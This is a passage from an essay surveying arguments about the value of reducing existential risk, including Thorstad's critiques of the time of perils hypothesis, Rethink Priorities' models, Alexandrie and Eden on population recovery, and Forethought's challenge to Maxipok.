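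Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, the person has a 64% chance of surviving it, and a long life may follow, so precautions are well worth taking. If it lasts all year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

When the perilous period is short, higher risk makes a proportional cut more valuable. If that period lasts two centuries and the risk afterward is 0.1%, a 10% cut is worth about 2*v* when the present risk is 2% and 16*v* when it is 20%. At Hubinger's rate of 10% per decade, or about 65% per century, the cut is worth 23*v* if the danger lasts two centuries but only about 1*v* if it lasts five.

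### Confusing cumulative risk with risk per century

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, separately discusses a calculation by Bostrom. Bostrom imagined that the Earth would support a billion people at a time for another billion years, giving 10¹⁶ future lives. He concluded that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives (10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸).

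That is correct only if "risk" means the cumulative risk over the billion years. People today mostly influence the risk in their own century and perhaps the next few. If every century carries a 20% risk, lowering this century's risk by a millionth of a percentage point saves about 50 lives in expectation. Lowering the cumulative risk by the same amount would require cutting the risk in each of the ten million centuries from 20% to the rate mentioned earlier of roughly one in a million, which is about 100,000 times lower.

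A 10% risk in a single century adds about as much to the total hazard as a one-in-a-million risk in each of 100,000 centuries. Later generations would therefore have to cooperate in keeping risk low, and nobody alive now can make them do so.

The size of the mistake depends on whether risk falls after this century. If it fell to one in a million per century, the rate Shulman expects once humanity is safe, the same tiny cut in this century's risk would save about ten million lives. That is a tenth of Bostrom's figure but 200,000 times the figure for a constant 20% risk.

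Thorstad finds a related error in estimates for particular dangers. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered a $250 billion programme that would reduce the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. They assumed that, without such a catastrophe, ten billion people would live on Earth for a million years. At their highest estimate of biological risk, 2% per century, the programme would cost about 13 cents per year of life saved.

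But people saved from a pandemic can still die in a nuclear war or an AI takeover. If the total risk from all causes is 20% per century, the cost rises to $50 per year of life. If the programme also lowers biological risk only in this century, the cost rises to $250. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100, so the two assumptions together make those charities better value than the programme.

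### A small chance of lasting safety

A supporter of reducing existential risk doesn't have to believe that risk will probably fall. Suppose someone sees a 99% chance that it will stay at 20% per century forever and a 1% chance that it will drop to one in a million after two centuries. A 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 0.1*v* in the first case and about 16,000*v* in the second. The expected value is about 160*v*, and almost all of it comes from the 1% chance that risk will drop.

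Shulman's argument is even stronger because he thinks lasting safety is more likely than not. Lowering the chance of lasting safety from 100% to 50% only halves the expected length of the future, which hardly matters when the future might last millions of years.

Thorstad accepts that even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong version of the time of perils hypothesis could make reducing risk astronomically valuable under many assumptions. One of his two replies is that the form of the hypothesis matters. Suppose risk falls to one in a million after two centuries, but every tenth century after that carries a 20% risk again. The 10% cut would then be worth about 0.8*v* instead of 16,000*v*. Low-risk periods add little value if high risk keeps returning, and someone who gives a 1% chance that "risk will fall" may mostly have futures of this kind in mind.

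Thorstad also argues that small probabilities can greatly lower the estimated value of reducing existential risk, even if no single doubt is decisive. If someone calculates that reducing the risk does 10¹⁵ times as much good as the best alternative, a one-in-100,000 chance of lasting safety lowers that figure by five orders of magnitude, to 10¹⁰. Doubts about the moral theory behind the calculation, or about whether the future will be good, may lower it by several more. Thorstad thinks uncertainty about the time of perils hypothesis alone might lower it by three to ten orders of magnitude.

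How much weight to give such small chances is a question in decision theory. Rethink Priorities warns that anyone who relies only on the AI version of the hypothesis may have to base their decisions on probabilities below 1%. People pay to avoid unlikely disasters, so a 1% chance is not too small to act on, but it is much harder to justify spending on a one-in-a-billion chance of an enormous benefit.

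The small-chance argument gives a reason to act, but it is not evidence that risk will fall. A person can expect risk to stay high and still act as though it will fall, because their actions matter most if it does. People's work to reduce existential risk is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous they expect the 22nd century to be.

### How the length and depth of the decline matter

*The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán's 2023 technical report for Rethink Priorities, extends the model in several ways. It counts in years instead of centuries, so it can represent a danger that passes within a few decades. It also varies how long a protective measure lasts. In one example, the risk is about 0.22% a year for a century, equivalent to 20% per century, and 0.01% a year afterwards. Halving the risk for the first five years is worth 28.6 years of a world like today's. If the higher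 risk never fell, the same reduction would be worth only about 2.5 years.

The report combines four courses of risk with five ways the value of each year might change. The courses are constant risk, gradually decaying risk, a single perilous period, and two perilous periods separated by a quiet interval. The table shows the value, in time lived in a world like today's, of reducing risk by 0.01% of its level for five years.

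| Course of risk | If every year has the same value | If value grows with the cube of time |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 4.4 hours | 4 months |
| Gradual decay | 4.6 hours | 7 months |
| Two perilous periods | 2.7 days | 44,000 years |
| One perilous period | 3.2 days | 55,000 years |

A second perilous period lowers the value of reducing risk now by less than a fifth, so the case for doing so doesn't require this to be the only dangerous time in history. This result differs from the example in which danger returned every ten centuries because here humanity has to get through only one more dangerous period before it is safe.

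A gradual decline in risk is hardly better than constant risk, presumably because under the report's settings most of the decline comes too late to help. A faster gradual decline would help, since a risk that halved every decade would be much more like a short perilous period.

Protection that lasted fifty years instead of five would also be about ten times more valuable in every row. If it lasted 2,000 years, it would be more valuable with two perilous periods than with one, probably because it would still be working when the second began. Muñoz Morán doubts that many measures have large effects for more than fifty years, because politics and technology change and someone else might have taken the same step a little later.

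In all 20 combinations, the value of reducing risk is finite, because risk never falls to zero. Finite values can still be extremely unequal, so this doesn't prevent a minuscule chance of one scenario from outweighing the rest, although *How bad would human extinction be?*, a Rethink Priorities summary of the work, infers that it does. A one-in-a-million chance of a single perilous period with cubic growth would contribute about 20 days to the average, over a hundred times the 4.4 hours for constant risk and constant value. The summary's conclusion that reducing risk has vast value only in certain scenarios, each requiring many assumptions, is sounder.

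### Whether population recovers after a catastrophe

All of these models treat extinction as the only catastrophe. The usual reason for giving extinction special priority comes from Parfit, who compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. If survivors of the first war eventually rebuild, most future people will still be born, whereas the second war prevents them all from being born.

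In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (a 2023 working paper that became a book chapter in 2025), Alexandrie and Eden question whether the population would recover from a disaster. They compare disasters by a "long-term value ratio", the percentage of future lives lost divided by the percentage of present lives lost. For extinction, the ratio is one. If a disaster kills 10% of people now but the population recovers, so that only 1% of future lives are lost, the ratio is 0.1. If the population instead stays 10% smaller for ever, the ratio is one, the same as for extinction.

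In their model, the ratio shows where an extra dollar does the most long-term good. They assume that governments care about present lives and have already balanced their spending so that an extra dollar benefits living people equally whichever disaster it helps prevent, which leaves how long the losses last as the only difference.

They then consider three theories of how many children people have:

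- Social norms determine family size. If half of humanity died, the survivors would have families of the usual size, so the population would remain half what it would otherwise have been.
- In a model by the economists Gary Becker and Robert Barro, parents weigh the benefits of children against the cost. After a plague, survivors have more land and machines each, so wages rise, as they did after the Black Death. People can then afford more children, but each hour spent on childcare costs more in lost earnings. The population may never recover and may even shrink further.
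- In Thomas Malthus's theory, food and other resources limit the population, so it grows back to its old level. But then a permanent increase in resources also raises the population permanently, and saving lives is not necessarily the best way to increase it.

A nuclear war might destroy factories and farmland in the same proportion as people. Alexandrie explains that none of the three theories would then predict a recovery, because each survivor would have as much land and equipment as before and no economic reason to have a larger family.

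This challenge applies even if the time of perils hypothesis is true. A long, safe future increases the loss from extinction, but it increases the loss from a permanent 50% fall in population by the same proportion. Lower risk in later centuries therefore can't by itself restore the special priority of preventing extinction.

Two of the assumptions are weak, though. If governments have neglected extinction compared with smaller disasters, as Ord and others believe, an extra dollar spent on preventing extinction may still do more good than one spent on smaller disasters. The other assumption requires family size to follow the same rules for a very long time, which is at least as uncertain as a constant hazard rate. Alexandrie and Eden urge considerable caution about their cost estimates. Their more modest conclusion, that nobody should simply assume the population would recover, is well supported.

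Low birth rates may also greatly reduce the number of future people, even without a catastrophe. Thorstad cites a projection by the economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if birth rates settle at about 1.66 children per woman. MacAskill had suggested that the number could be 50 quadrillion. Extinction would still be a terrible loss with 30 billion future lives at stake, but that is less than four times the number of people alive today.

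### Lasting changes short of catastrophe

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) questions Bostrom's "Maxipok" rule of thumb, under which people who want to do good impartially should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. The rule works if nearly every possible future is either excellent or almost worthless. If many futures lie between these extremes, making a surviving civilisation somewhat better could be just as important as avoiding catastrophe.

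Suppose terrorists could use new bioweapons to kill everyone, and a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. The government would also permanently limit freedom and diversity, making every later period 5% less valuable. If the future without these limits is worth 100, a 99% chance of reaching it has an expected value of 99, while the government guarantees a future worth 95. Maxipok still favours the government, because it lowers the risk of extinction.

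The comparison depends on how the risk changes over time. If terrorists posed the same 1% risk in each of the next six centuries, humanity's chance of surviving without the government would be about 94%, and the government would be the slightly better choice. So people could agree about this century's danger and the harm of authoritarian rule but disagree about the government because they expect different risks in the 2300s.

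One defence of Maxipok is that civilisations above some moral threshold will gradually converge on the best way to live. Forethought replies that a dictator might learn what is right and not care, or avoid learning it. Another defence is that value has an upper limit which many good futures would approach. But suffering may have no such limit, so futures could still vary greatly in how bad they are. Different groups might also divide up space and use their shares very differently. The future as a whole would then have intermediate value, even if each group's own society were either excellent or worthless.

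Extinction may not be the only event with permanent effects, though a sceptic could argue that smaller changes fade with time. Forethought considers a lock-in this century, through the AI-enforced institutions and space settlement already described, at least as likely as extinction. A temporary advantage might cause one. For example, a dictator who held power for ten years could use that time to secure another twenty, and then use advanced AI to make the regime permanent.

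Improving the future also does more good if people survive to enjoy it. If the risk stays at 20% per century, making every later century 5% better is worth 0.2*v*. If the risk instead falls to 0.1% per century after two centuries, the same improvement is worth 32*v*, twice as much as cutting this century's risk by a tenth. A lasting fall in risk therefore strengthens the case for both reducing risk now and improving later centuries. These figures don't show which is the better use of money, because nobody knows what either would cost.

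### The benefit to people alive today

The case for preventing a catastrophe that would kill people already alive does not depend on any of these arguments. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* makes this case for readers who give little or no weight to bringing new people into existence. Extinction would mean billions of premature deaths, so even fairly small reductions in its probability could be cost-effective.

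Lowering the chance of extinction in the near future by one in 10,000 would save about 800,000 of the eight billion people now alive, in expectation. Charities that distribute bed nets against malaria can save a life for about $5,000, so they would need $4 billion to save as many. Any programme that achieved the reduction for less would save more lives per dollar, even if humanity had no long future.

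Thorstad accepts that some efforts may pass this test, and says his models do little to weaken the case for them. Alexandrie and Eden likewise say that many measures against global catastrophes are likely to be worth their cost by ordinary standards. The test favours work on dangers expected soon. It gives almost no reason to prevent a catastrophe in 2150, because hardly anyone alive today would still be living then. But if Hubinger is right about the next decade, the case for acting now doesn't depend on how dangerous the following centuries will be.
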